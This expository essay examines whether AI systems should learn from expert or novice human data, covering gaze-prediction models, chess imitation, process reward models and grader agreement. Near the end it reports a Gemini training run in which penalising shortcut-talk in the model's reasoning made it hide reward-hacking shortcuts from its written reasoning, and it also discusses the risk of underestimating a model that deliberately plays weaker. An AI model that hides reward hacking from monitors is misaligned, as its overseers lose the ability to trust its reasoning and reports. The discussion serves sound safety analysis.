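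The limit of one half applies to choices with two options. When people's mistakes are spread over many wrong answers, the right answer can be the most popular even if far fewer than half of them choose it. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, created simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on text from 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

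Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. A model can still outperform everyone in its training data if people contribute more on the subjects they know. For two people a and b, they show that this requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r_a(x) is how well a handles situation x and g(a|x) is the share of the data on that situation that comes from a. In their simulations, people who knew as little as 1% of the facts could together train a nearly perfect model, provided there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

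Gaze recordings from a laboratory don't usually meet this condition. If every viewer watches every clip, each supplies the same share of the data on every scene, so the second bracket is always zero. A developer could instead show motorcyclists more clips with motorcycles, but would first have to know which viewers are good at which scenes.

Medical studies offer some evidence about when pooling diagnoses works. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined physicians' independent diagnoses of online cases into weighted lists. Groups of non-specialists did better than individual specialists, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. But in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, groups read lower-back X-rays more accurately than their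 best member only when the members were similarly skilled.

If one reader is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, their majority vote is right about 74% of the time. This is worse than following the best reader alone, because the two weaker readers outvote the better one too often.

A crowd's gaze can carry useful information even when few of its members could make the diagnosis. *Nodule Detection with Eye Movements* (2016) used recordings of more than 100 laypeople looking at 14 chest X-rays, seven of which contained a possibly cancerous nodule. A statistical model combined their eye movements with the brightness of the image to pick out six regions on each X-ray that might contain a nodule. The researchers found that the eye movements contained information that might help radiologists.

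This fits Litchfield and colleagues' finding that students benefited from watching an untrained person's search for nodules. But nodules are visible, and a crowd of laypeople may help much less with hazards that are out of sight.

### Averaging two good ways of looking

Pooling can cause problems even when nobody makes a mistake. For example, when two experienced drivers approach a parked van, one might watch its front edge while the other looks underneath it for feet.

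| | Front edge | Under the van | Road ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Second driver | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The average matches neither driver's attention. If a person has to give a place at least half their attention to notice a pedestrian there in time, both drivers would succeed and someone who followed the average would fail. A machine that processes the whole image at once might do well with an attention weight of 0.35 on each place, so a developer would have to test whether averaging does harm. Averaging the coordinates of the two drivers' gaze would be riskier, since the midpoint might fall on a wheel that neither looked at.

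The usual gaze objective averages people automatically. If G₁ and G₂ are two people's gaze maps for the same scene, then the model's map S that minimises

D(G₁‖S) + D(G₂‖S)

is their average, (G₁ + G₂)/2. The model is therefore in the position of the chess imitator at a temperature of 1. A developer could lower the temperature of the gaze map so that it concentrates on the most popular places. This would remove much of the aimless looking that differs from person to person, but also the glances of the few drivers who checked for a hidden pedestrian. An average would at least keep a little of their attention.

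### Keeping the groups apart

Choosing one group avoids mixing its habits with another's, at the cost of data. Suppose a developer has 100 recordings from experts, who give a parked van 0.7 of their gaze, and 1,000 from novices, who give it 0.1. Pooling them sets a target of

(100 × 0.7 + 1,000 × 0.1) / 1,100 ≈ 0.15

which is close to the novices' figure simply because there are more of them. Training only on the experts sets the target at 0.7, but the model has to learn what vans, roads and pedestrians look like from a tenth as many recordings as the novices could supply. It also loses anything novices do better, such as their longer looks at oncoming motorcycles.

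A developer can also keep all the recordings and label each with the person's skill level. The model takes the label as an input during training, so it learns a different map for each level. The developer then sets the label to "expert" when the system is in use. In the example, the target for experts stays at 0.7, while all 1,100 recordings can help the model learn what streets look like.

In chess, *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine separate models of the original Maia with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It predicted moves better than the original 1100 and 1900 models in almost every pairing of ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-2's successor, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of human moves on a common test, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for whichever original model was closest to the player's rating. Most of Maia-3's gain probably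 comes from its new architecture, since Maia-2 already took ratings as inputs. But Maia-2's 0.4-point lead over the original models suggests that training one model on players of every level, with their ratings as inputs, does not reduce accuracy.

Maia-3 represents skill as a position between two lists of numbers that it learns in training, e_weak and e_strong. For a player rated k,

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

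On this scale, a player rated 1100 is 78% "weak" and 22% "strong", and a player rated 1900 is 62% "weak" and 38% "strong". *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) explains that a researcher can adjust the rating without changing anything else in the network. Raising the rating makes the network use deeper attention layers. The project's website, Maia Chess, offers an engine for any rating from 600 to 2600. *UniMaia* (2026) steers a chess model with written prompts.

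A model that imitates weak players on request may represent more about a position than its moves suggest. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied more than a million positions in which the chess model Maia-2 blundered when set to the lowest rating but played the best move at higher ones. The researchers trained simple detectors to identify 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's internal activity. The detectors were about 96% accurate, with almost no difference between ratings, so the model still represented threats when its moves failed to address them.

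The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns this internal activity into a move. With the rating still set below 1200, the model's accuracy at finding the best move in new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the rating label had mostly changed how the model used its knowledge.

This is encouraging for a developer who has to include novices in the data, because learning to imitate them need not erase what the model learned from experts. But it does not show that novices alone would have been enough, because Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, and Jiao and colleagues selected positions that it could already solve at a high rating. A driving model trained only on people who never check behind vans may have no expert knowledge to recover. Someone who tests a model while it imitates novices could also underestimate what it can do.

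Expert and novice labels are only as reliable as the criterion used to assign them. A chess rating summarises hundreds of results, while a driver might be labelled an expert for years of driving or for passing a test that rewards caution. Labels also don't capture differences within a group. If one driver watches the edge of a van and another looks under it, both could be labelled "expert", and the model would average them.

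Labelling the data by individual would separate those two, if each had supplied enough of it. *Matilda* (2026) reports that an earlier method needed at least 5,000 games to adapt the original Maia to one player, while the newer Maia4All needs about 20. Maia4All starts from the profiles of typical players instead of learning each person from scratch. Something similar might work for drivers, but the developer would still have to decide which driver the car should copy.

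When nobody knows how skilled the people are, a model can try to infer it from their actions. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's actions are a mixture of good and bad, and that people differ only in the proportions. Its method learns to predict who performed each action. Actions that come disproportionately from the same people are probably of the same kind, so the method can use these predictions to sort the actions into two kinds and estimate the proportion of each kind in each person's actions.

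The experiments trained simulated bodies to move by imitating six simulated demonstrators, whose share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%. On a four-legged body, a standard imitation method scored 1,387 when trained on all the demonstrators' actions and 5,660 when trained only on the good ones. The new method scored 6,085 without labels showing which actions were good. On the other three bodies, it also did much better than the standard method trained on all the actions.

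But the method can mistake the good actions for the bad ones. Suppose Ana performs one kind of action 90% of the time and Ben performs it 20% of the time. The data fit equally well if that kind is good and Ana is the expert, or if it is bad and Ben is the expert. Pan and colleagues resolved this by asking an expert to check five actions, and found that checking one worked about as well.

That solution takes little effort when an expert can recognise a good action on sight. It would be harder with gaze, since instructors might disagree about where to look. The simulated demonstrators also all drew on the same good and bad behaviours, whereas real drivers can be good or bad in many ways. A method that sorts their gaze into two kinds might separate city drivers from country drivers, and an expert asked which kind is better would then have no single right answer to give.

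## Experts and non-experts as graders of written reasoning

Written reasoning seems easier to grade than gaze. To supervise it, developers train a reward model to predict the marks that people or other models give to each step. For each step i of a new solution, it estimates the probability pᵢ that a grader would call the step correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score a solution with n steps:

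score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The developer can have the system write many solutions and keep the highest-scoring one, or train it to write solutions that score higher. Either way, the result depends on what the graders count as a correct step.

### The first graders

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first full comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task, using grade-school word problems. They gave graders a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if someone would have to undo it to reach the right solution.

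To qualify, candidates had to grade at least three of four test solutions the same way as three of the researchers, who had been unanimous. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed. Four solutions make a coarse test, since a person who agreed with the researchers half the time would still have a 31% chance of passing. The researchers later discarded the marks of four of the 21 because those four agreed too rarely with other graders.

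Without a reward model, a system trained only on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate written solutions got 22.3% wrong. But among problems with the right final answer, graders found a mistake in 19.8% of the first system's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. In one solution with the right answer, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

When a reward model trained on the graders' marks was used to choose among the second system's solutions, final errors fell to 14.1% and reasoning errors to 3.5%. A reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well, at 14.8% and 4.4%. Its predictions matched the graders' marks more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They also warn that mathematics may be unusual, because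 wrong steps rarely lead to right answers there.

The error rates depend heavily on the graders. Two people graded each solution in the final evaluation. For the system that imitated written solutions, the reasoning error rate was 4.8% if both graders had to find a mistake and 18.0% if only one did. One grader marked a solution wrong because of a blank line that the researchers would have ignored.

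The two graders agreed on 87% of these solutions, which sounds high. But most of the solutions were correct, so graders who passed solutions at random would often agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each grader passes 89% of solutions, chance agreement is 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80, and κ is about 0.35, close to the 0.34 that Uesato and colleagues report. On the training solutions, which came from problems the model usually got wrong, κ for finding the first mistake was 0.915. They explain that a wrong final answer usually comes from a clear mistake, while mistakes in a solution with the right answer can be subtle. Graders therefore agreed least about solutions that reached the right answer, where checking the answer cannot reveal bad reasoning.

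Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more marks, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. Graders marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They saw the final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one way of reaching it. Before starting the main phase, they had to match the researchers' marks on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers then continued to mix in check questions and removed graders whose work got worse.

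The resulting reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both. In that comparison, the large reward model graded the solutions because human grading cost too much.

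Both projects chose graders who agreed with the researchers, so in practice the reference group was the research team. A candidate who noticed a mistake the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it. This risk is small in school mathematics, where three people who agree on a solution are rarely all wrong, but it grows as the problems get harder.

### One proof, marked twice

Suppose a system has to prove that if n is odd and not divisible by 3, then n² − 1 is divisible by 24. It writes two solutions with the same first two steps. The marks below are invented but illustrate two common mistakes.

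| Step | Expert's mark | Novice's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Both solutions: n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1) | Correct | Correct |
| Both solutions: one of n − 1, n and n + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it isn't n, so the product is divisible by 3 | Correct | Correct |
| First solution: n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so the product is divisible by 8, and therefore by 24 | Correct | Gap |
| Second solution: both factors are even, so the product is divisible by 4; it is also divisible by 6; 4 × 6 = 24, so it is divisible by 24 | Wrong | Correct |

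The first solution doesn't explain that the product is divisible by 8, and not just by 4, because one of any two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4. An expert supplies this reason without thinking, while a novice may not see where the 8 comes from. The last step of the second solution looks more complete but is invalid, since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24.

Suppose a reward model learns to give 0.95 to a step its grader would accept and 0.2 to a step its grader would reject. Trained on the expert's marks, it scores the first solution 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 and the second 0.95² × 0.2 ≈ 0.18. Training on the novice's marks swaps the two scores, so the model picks the invalid proof. Checking only the final answer would not help, because both solutions reach a true conclusion.

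The expert is clearly right about the second solution, but the first is more debatable. In a program that teaches school students, the missing reason may be what the student needs, and acting on the novice's complaint would improve the explanation. An expert who fills gaps automatically may also fill one that the system could not have filled.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of new undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged whether proofs were valid. The undergraduates spent proportionately more time on surface features, while the mathematicians' eyes moved back and forth more. According to a later account on Oxford University Press's blog, the difference in back-and-forth movement was clearest where the proof left the reason for a deduction unstated, so the mathematicians seem to have worked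 to fill the gaps rather than overlooking them. The mathematicians did not always agree on whether a proof was valid, even when it was short.

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared how graduate students, undergraduates and a language model graded the same work in university proof courses. On the quality of solutions, the graduates and undergraduates agreed 87% of the time, the graduates and the model 67%, and the undergraduates and the model 63%. When the two groups of students disagreed, it was often because one grader had missed an error. The model often found the errors but punished them more harshly, and it sometimes marked down an approach that differed from the instructor's. It was also the model, not the less experienced students, that required more explicit reasoning. But undergraduates who work as teaching assistants are hardly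 novices, so the study provides little evidence about people who find the material difficult.

A larger gap appeared when readers judged from abstracts whether research had "substantially resolved" questions in astronomy. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had a non-expert and a professional annotation team label the same 90 items, and their agreement was only 0.17. The non-expert was more generous. The paper attributes this partly to the instructions, which did not specify how sceptical readers should be. With one non-expert and one team, we can't separate the effect of expertise from the habits of these readers.

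### Models that mark the steps

Human grading is expensive, and much recent work replaces it. Some methods have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and score the step by how often the final answer is right, but a bad argument for a true conclusion can score well. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and uses them to train a reward model that reads ordinary mathematical prose. Lean rejects proofs with gaps, but a person or model must first translate the prose into Lean. If the translator supplies a missing reason, as an expert reader would, Lean can't detect that the original left it out.

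Such checks work best where formal rules define what is correct. *StepSafe* (2026) trains models to intervene when an AI agent is about to do something unsafe. GPT-5.6 proposes a label for each step, and a second model accepts, revises or rejects it. The second model looks for typical mistakes, such as inventing a consent requirement that isn't in the policy. People do almost none of this labelling, though people wrote the policy and the list of mistakes.

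Such labels are more reliable for some types of step than for others. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents before answering. The research team checked 50 of the system's attempts and agreed with 84% of the labels. Agreement measured by κ was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The paper attributes the low figure for reasoning to the difficulty of judging whether a piece of reasoning adds anything new and useful. If so, the labels are least reliable for the steps that process supervision was meant to grade.

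*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gave models different expert personas, as a developer might do to get expert marks, and found that the choice of model affected the labels more than the persona did. One model's labels under different personas agreed with a κ of about 0.68 to 0.90, while labels from different models with the same persona agreed at only 0.48 to 0.64.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a reward model for steps is still a learned judge, so a system can learn to exploit it. The paper recommends programmed checks instead where possible. These would catch the 4 × 6 mistake but would not settle how much explanation a proof needs.

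### How far experts agree

For harder proofs, developers need graders with suitable expertise. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of AI-written proofs, received problems that suited their background and could decline to grade proofs they did not understand. They marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. But a judge can be certain and still disagree with another expert. Two experts grading graph theory answers for *GTBench* (2026) reached a κ of 0.57 on one comparison and 0.52 on another. Their agreement with a model judge was similar, with κ between 0.48 and 0.64.

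Averages can hide these disagreements. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 proofs by 14 models. Each model's average grade from the automatic grader closely tracked its average from the experts, with correlations of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends human checks on individual grades. A grader that is too harsh on one proof and too lenient on the next can still rank the models correctly, but a model trained on its grades would learn from each of those errors.

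It is also hard to tell which is wrong when a person and a model disagree. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a rule passed a proof only if all three model judgments passed it. Its verdicts differed from the human grader's on 121 of 1,000 proofs. A stronger model regraded 40 of these without seeing the earlier marks and agreed with the human on 22, just over half. This evidence doesn't justify automatically trusting either the human or the cheaper judges.

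The largest body of data comes from medicine. HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, includes doctor-written criteria for judging a chatbot's replies. Doctors also graded replies against 34 shared criteria, marking each as met or not met. They judged whole replies rather than individual reasoning steps, but the task is similar to grading steps because each mark covers one narrow question.

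In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks by 186 doctors. Usually two doctors graded each case, meaning one reply on one criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since doctors marked 77% of criteria as met, two doctors marking at random at that rate would disagree about 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 35% of the time. κ is therefore very roughly 1 − 0.225/0.35 ≈ 0.36, close to the figure for the word-problem graders.

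The identity of the doctor accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The disagreement therefore doesn't come mainly from a few harsh or lenient graders. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as mostly inconsistency from case to case, but their analysis has no separate term for the case itself, so some of that share must come from real differences between good and bad replies.

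The odds that doctors disagreed were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical question had no settled answer. Doctors did not agree more on cases in their apparent specialty, but the researchers guessed each doctor's specialty from the cases they graded, so they could easily have missed an effect. A developer who wants more consistent grades would probably gain more from adding missing details to the conversations than from searching for better doctors.

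Later projects have used models to apply the doctors' criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to apply 41,180 of them to Google's AI-written search summaries. GPT-4.1's agreement with doctors was 0.707 on a measure that averages accuracy on "met" and "not met" marks, where 1 is perfect. On the same measure, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for another model and 0.672 for doctors compared with one another.

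These models match a typical doctor about as well as a second doctor would. That is a good reason to use them where a single doctor's mark would be acceptable, but it doesn't show that the models or the doctors are right. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), in which three experts each made 1,050 judgements, argues that because experts can reasonably disagree, nobody should treat their labels as the truth.

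Changing which model does the grading also changes how strict the grading is. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of Chinese medical questions, GPT-5.1 gave all 11 models fewer positive marks than a grader built to match doctors did. *MeditronFO* found that its grader was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation but stricter on criteria shared across conversations, so no fixed correction would make the two graders' scores comparable.

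### What the written steps leave out

The graders discussed so far disagreed about text that they could all read. That text may also be a poor record of how the expert or the system reached the answer.

Experts can describe their own methods inaccurately. Mathematicians have reported skimming a proof before reading it line by line, but Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, tracked expert mathematicians' eyes as they read whole research papers and individual proofs, and found no sign of skimming. Some mathematicians may mean something subtler by the word. But a developer who asked experts to write down their method, and trained a system to follow it, could teach the system a step that the experts do not take.

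The same caution applies to language models. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of a model's reasoning happens in the activity of its network, and that the written steps need not represent it. They also expected process supervision to have a safety advantage, because when people judge each action on its merits, a system gains nothing by manipulating later results, such as users' reports of satisfaction. This argument assumes the judges can see the action. If they see only a description, the system can raise its score by changing the description.

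In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts were ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of them fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

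Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

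If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, and someone who counted hacking-related terms would have seen a large one, even though the behaviour got worse.

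Written reasoning still has some value despite these figures. At the start of the run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work on safety at Google DeepMind, think their research has helped move the field away from the belief that such reasoning is often unfaithful. Both views can be right if the reasoning is informative until training rewards the model for how that reasoning reads. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

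This affects the two uses of a reward model differently. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the system that wrote them, so that system had no chance to learn what the graders liked. A system trained against the marks can learn this, and can then match an approved description of a process without following the process. More expert graders are only a partial remedy. A mathematician can catch the 4 × 6 mistake because it is on the page, but would find nothing to mark wrong if a system looked up the answer and then wrote a flawless proof.

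## How to test a choice of reference group

To test whether a reference group was a good choice, a developer needs evidence from outside the group, because graders can agree with one another, and drivers can look in the same places, even when they are the wrong people to imitate. Researchers who build hazard perception tests have a similar problem and have tried two solutions. One is the known-groups validation described earlier, and the other is outcome validation, which checks scores against real-world results such as crashes.

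### What a difference between groups can prove

Most studies use known-groups validation. Raftery and Wundersitz point out that this method assumes experienced drivers have better hazard perception than novices. It is a sensible first check on a test, but citing the scores as proof that experienced drivers are better is circular.

The British practice of keeping the clips that separate the groups makes the reasoning more circular, and the Czech researchers did something similar. Before comparing their two tests, Ventsislavova and colleagues tried 31 clips on 40 people. Six transport psychologists then chose the final clips, based partly on how well each had separated novices from experienced drivers. The main study used new participants, so the experienced drivers could still have done worse, but the choice of clips made that less likely.

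When a test finds no difference between novice and experienced drivers, researchers tend to blame the test. Ventsislavova and colleagues suggest that a test in Singapore failed because its clips lacked the clues that experienced drivers normally use. Raftery and Wundersitz point out that a Norwegian study that found no difference had 130 novices and only 28 experienced drivers. Both explanations are plausible, but if researchers always blame the test, no result can count as evidence against the assumption that the groups differ.

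Helman and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced motorcyclists responded to hazards later than novices did, unless they had taken advanced training. One possible reason is that the novices had recently practised for the official test. An earlier British study found that 96% of candidates used practice materials. Whether someone concludes that the test was faulty or that the experienced riders had got worse depends on whether they trust experience or the test. Comparing the two groups again would not settle the question.

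Crash records avoid this circularity because they do not depend on anyone's choice of clips. TRL's review *How Can We Produce Safer New Drivers?* cites a study of 911 American high school students, who reported 3.2 collisions per 10,000 miles over their first 250 miles of driving alone and about 0.7 by the time they had driven 1,000 miles. After that, the rate mostly stayed between 0.5 and 1.0. This is good evidence that early experience makes drivers safer, though it does not show that they became safer by looking in different places. It also suggests that a developer might gain less than expected by recruiting drivers with twenty years' experience instead of two.

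Crash records can count against experts too. In a study mentioned in the same review, licensed racing drivers had worse records on public roads than ordinary drivers.

### Linking test scores to crashes

Three large studies have compared hazard perception scores with crashes. The Department for Transport's *Cohort II*, by Wells and colleagues (2008), followed British learners while the country was introducing its test. Boufous and colleagues (2011) studied young drivers in New South Wales, and Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015) drivers in Queensland, in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* The table gives their main results for the first year or so, with 95% intervals where available.

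| Place | Drivers | Source of crash data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 10,000 replied after six months and 3,600 after a year | Drivers' own reports | High scorers had 4.5% fewer relevant crashes than the lowest scorers who passed |
| New South Wales | 20,822 aged 17 to 24 | Police records | Drivers who had failed at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (1.27 to 2.63) |
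| Queensland | A large sample of new drivers | Drivers' own reports | Drivers below the researchers' pass mark were 25% more likely to crash (6% to 48%) |

All three estimates link test failures to crashes, but the links are modest. In New South Wales, crash risk was higher only for men who had failed at least twice, with two failures going with 2.5 times the risk. Raftery and Wundersitz consider this the best of the three estimates because both the test results and the crashes came from official records. They also suggest that people who fail repeatedly may differ in other ways, such as how well they understand the language of the test or how willing they are to take risks.

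The Queensland researchers chose the pass mark that best predicted crashes in their data. A cut-off chosen this way usually predicts less well on new data, so 25% may be too high. They also found that drivers' crash risk over the following year was 21% higher for each extra second they took to respond, a result that avoids this problem. The three researchers had designed the test themselves, however. Helman and colleagues say that only the tests in Britain and New South Wales have been independently evaluated. Even the British evaluation was not wholly independent, since two of its five authors, Grayson and Sexton, had written TRL's account of developing the test.

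The British study also examined whether introducing the test had made new drivers safer, as distinct from whether high scorers crash less. Later accounts give different results. Raftery and Wundersitz report 3% fewer crashes of the relevant kind among drivers who had taken the test, while Ventsislavova and colleagues give 17.4%. A university's case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of research, gives 11% for certain types of accident. The figures may cover different crashes or different comparisons. Drivers who learned before and after the test was introduced could also differ in other ways, and the Department for Transport warns that the associations in the study are not necessarily causal.

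Other studies found weaker links or none. An early British trial, summarised in *Hazard perception testing*, allowed for age, mileage and experience and found a link between scores and accidents that was not statistically significant. The Californian training study described earlier found no correlation between scores and later crashes. Even a firm correlation would not show that raising people's scores prevents crashes. According to TRL's *Driver2020 Summary of Findings*, none of the measures offered in a recent British trial, including hazard perception training, reduced collisions, although few people took them up.

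### Age and distance

A simple count of crashes can make the wrong group look safe. In the Czech study, 59 of the 112 experienced drivers had been in a collision, compared with 16 of the 113 novices. But the experienced drivers had been driving for about twenty years on average, so they had had far more time to crash. A developer who recruited only people without collisions would have taken mostly novices, many of whom were still at driving school.

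Distance matters as well as time. Suppose Ana drives 12,000 miles a year and averages one crash per 100,000 miles, while Ben drives 2,000 miles a year and averages one per 25,000. Their expected crashes per year are

Ana: 12,000 / 100,000 = 0.12

Ben: 2,000 / 25,000 = 0.08

Ben crashes less often each year but is four times as likely to crash on any given mile. Dividing crashes by distance makes the comparison fairer, but not completely fair, because a driver has different opportunities to crash in 10,000 miles on motorways than in 10,000 miles on city streets.

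Researchers also have to separate age from experience. If they ignore age, they may mistake the effects of growing up for effects of experience, but adjusting for age may remove some of the effect of experience, especially when almost all the novices are young. The best remedy is to recruit people who learned to drive at different ages, including new drivers who are 45 and experienced drivers who are 25.

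Many crashes are also weak evidence of how well a driver perceives hazards. Raftery and Wundersitz give the example of a driver hit from behind. Another driver may spot a hazard promptly but have no time to avoid it. Databases also don't record the crashes that good drivers avoided.

Crashes are rare, so detecting even a useful difference in crash rates takes thousands of drivers. Suppose 8% of drivers in one group crash in a year and 10% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,200 drivers in each group, far more than any gaze study has had.

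Researchers therefore look for outcomes that happen more often. Wu and colleagues, who built the Chinese prediction test, used traffic violations and found that drivers with more violations tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.28). But a recorded violation means that a driver broke a rule and was caught, which may have little to do with where the driver looks. Raftery and Wundersitz describe a study by Botzer and colleagues that followed 33 students for six weeks and found that those with worse hazard perception braked harshly more often. But harsh braking is sometimes the right response, such as when a child runs into the road, so someone has to decide which braking counts as bad driving. Outcomes that are easier to collect may depend more on disputed standards like this one.

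### When the same readers supply the gaze and the answers

The same circularity can occur when researchers test whether expert gaze helps an AI system. In PET/CT scans for cancer, patients receive a radioactive form of sugar, and tissue that uses a lot of sugar appears bright. Many tumours appear bright, but so do some healthy tissues, such as brown fat. *GazeXPErT* (Wu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 13 doctors as they looked for tumours in 346 scans. Two doctors read each scan, one from a group of six trainees and one from a group of seven qualified specialists.

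The researchers then trained a standard program to outline tumours, with and without the doctors' gaze. They measured the overlap between the program's outline A and the reference outline B with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A score of 1 means the outlines match exactly, and 0 means they do not overlap. Gaze raised the average score from 0.601 to 0.682. It also raised the share of the program's marked spots that matched a reference tumour from 51% to 67%, and the share of reference tumours the program found from 77% to 86%.

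These are large gains, but the reference outlines came from the same reading sessions as the gaze. When a doctor looked at a bright spot and pressed a key, the software proposed an outline near where the doctor had last looked, and the doctor accepted, resized or rejected it. If a doctor mistook brown fat for a tumour, the gaze map and the reference outline would both reflect the mistake, and a program that followed the gaze would be scored as correct for repeating it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that biases shared by the gaze and the labels may explain some of the improvement, and that their experiment cannot separate this from a real benefit.

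The experiment also does not show whether specialists' gaze was better than trainees', because the researchers combined the two. They did not test the program with gaze recorded on a different scan, either. The program received gaze as an input instead of learning to reproduce it, so it would need a doctor to look at each new scan.

The data would support a better test. The researchers kept separate gaze files for trainees and specialists, and doctors in Tübingen had already labelled the same scans for an earlier project. Someone could train a separate program on each group's gaze and score both against the Tübingen labels. The specialists agreed with those labels on 76% of tumours and the trainees on 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

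The Tübingen labels are still doctors' opinions. Biopsies and later scans would be a more independent check, but doctors usually biopsy only spots that somebody found suspicious. A tumour that every reader overlooked would therefore be missing from the answer key unless it grew enough to appear on a later scan.

### An experiment with five versions of one model

A developer could test whose gaze to use by training five versions of a driving model that differ only in the gaze they learn from.

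| Version | Gaze used in training | What comparing it with the expert version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Experts' gaze maps | – |
| Novice | Novices' maps of the same scenes | Whether the choice of people matters |
| Mixed | Half from each group | Whether pooling does harm |
| Shuffled | Experts' maps attached to the wrong scenes | Whether it matters where the experts looked in each scene |
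| None | No gaze | Whether gaze is worth recording at all |

The experiment would run as follows:

1. Before collecting data, the developer publishes the standard: which events count as failures, how bad each one is, how much delay is acceptable, and which comparison will decide the result.
2. The developer recruits experts and novices by a stated criterion, ideally with similar ages in both groups, and records how far each person has driven.
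3. Everyone sees the same scenes with the same instructions, and each group supplies the same number of recordings per scene.
4. The developer trains all five versions on the same driving demonstrations, so that the experts' steering cannot help the expert version. Each version that uses gaze gets the same number of maps and the same effort in tuning the gaze term's weight. The developer repeats the training several times from different random starting points.
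5. All the versions drive through new simulated scenarios, and the simulator counts collisions and delays without asking anyone whether the driving looked good.
6. The developer analyses the results as planned and publishes them whichever version wins.

The shuffled version is a control, as it was in the chart-reading experiments, where shuffling the gaze used as a loose guide removed its benefit.

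The third step involves a compromise. Film shows everyone the same scene, but people may search it differently when watching than when driving. A simulator with scripted traffic lets people drive through nearly the same scene, although a cautious driver will reach the parked van later than a bold one.

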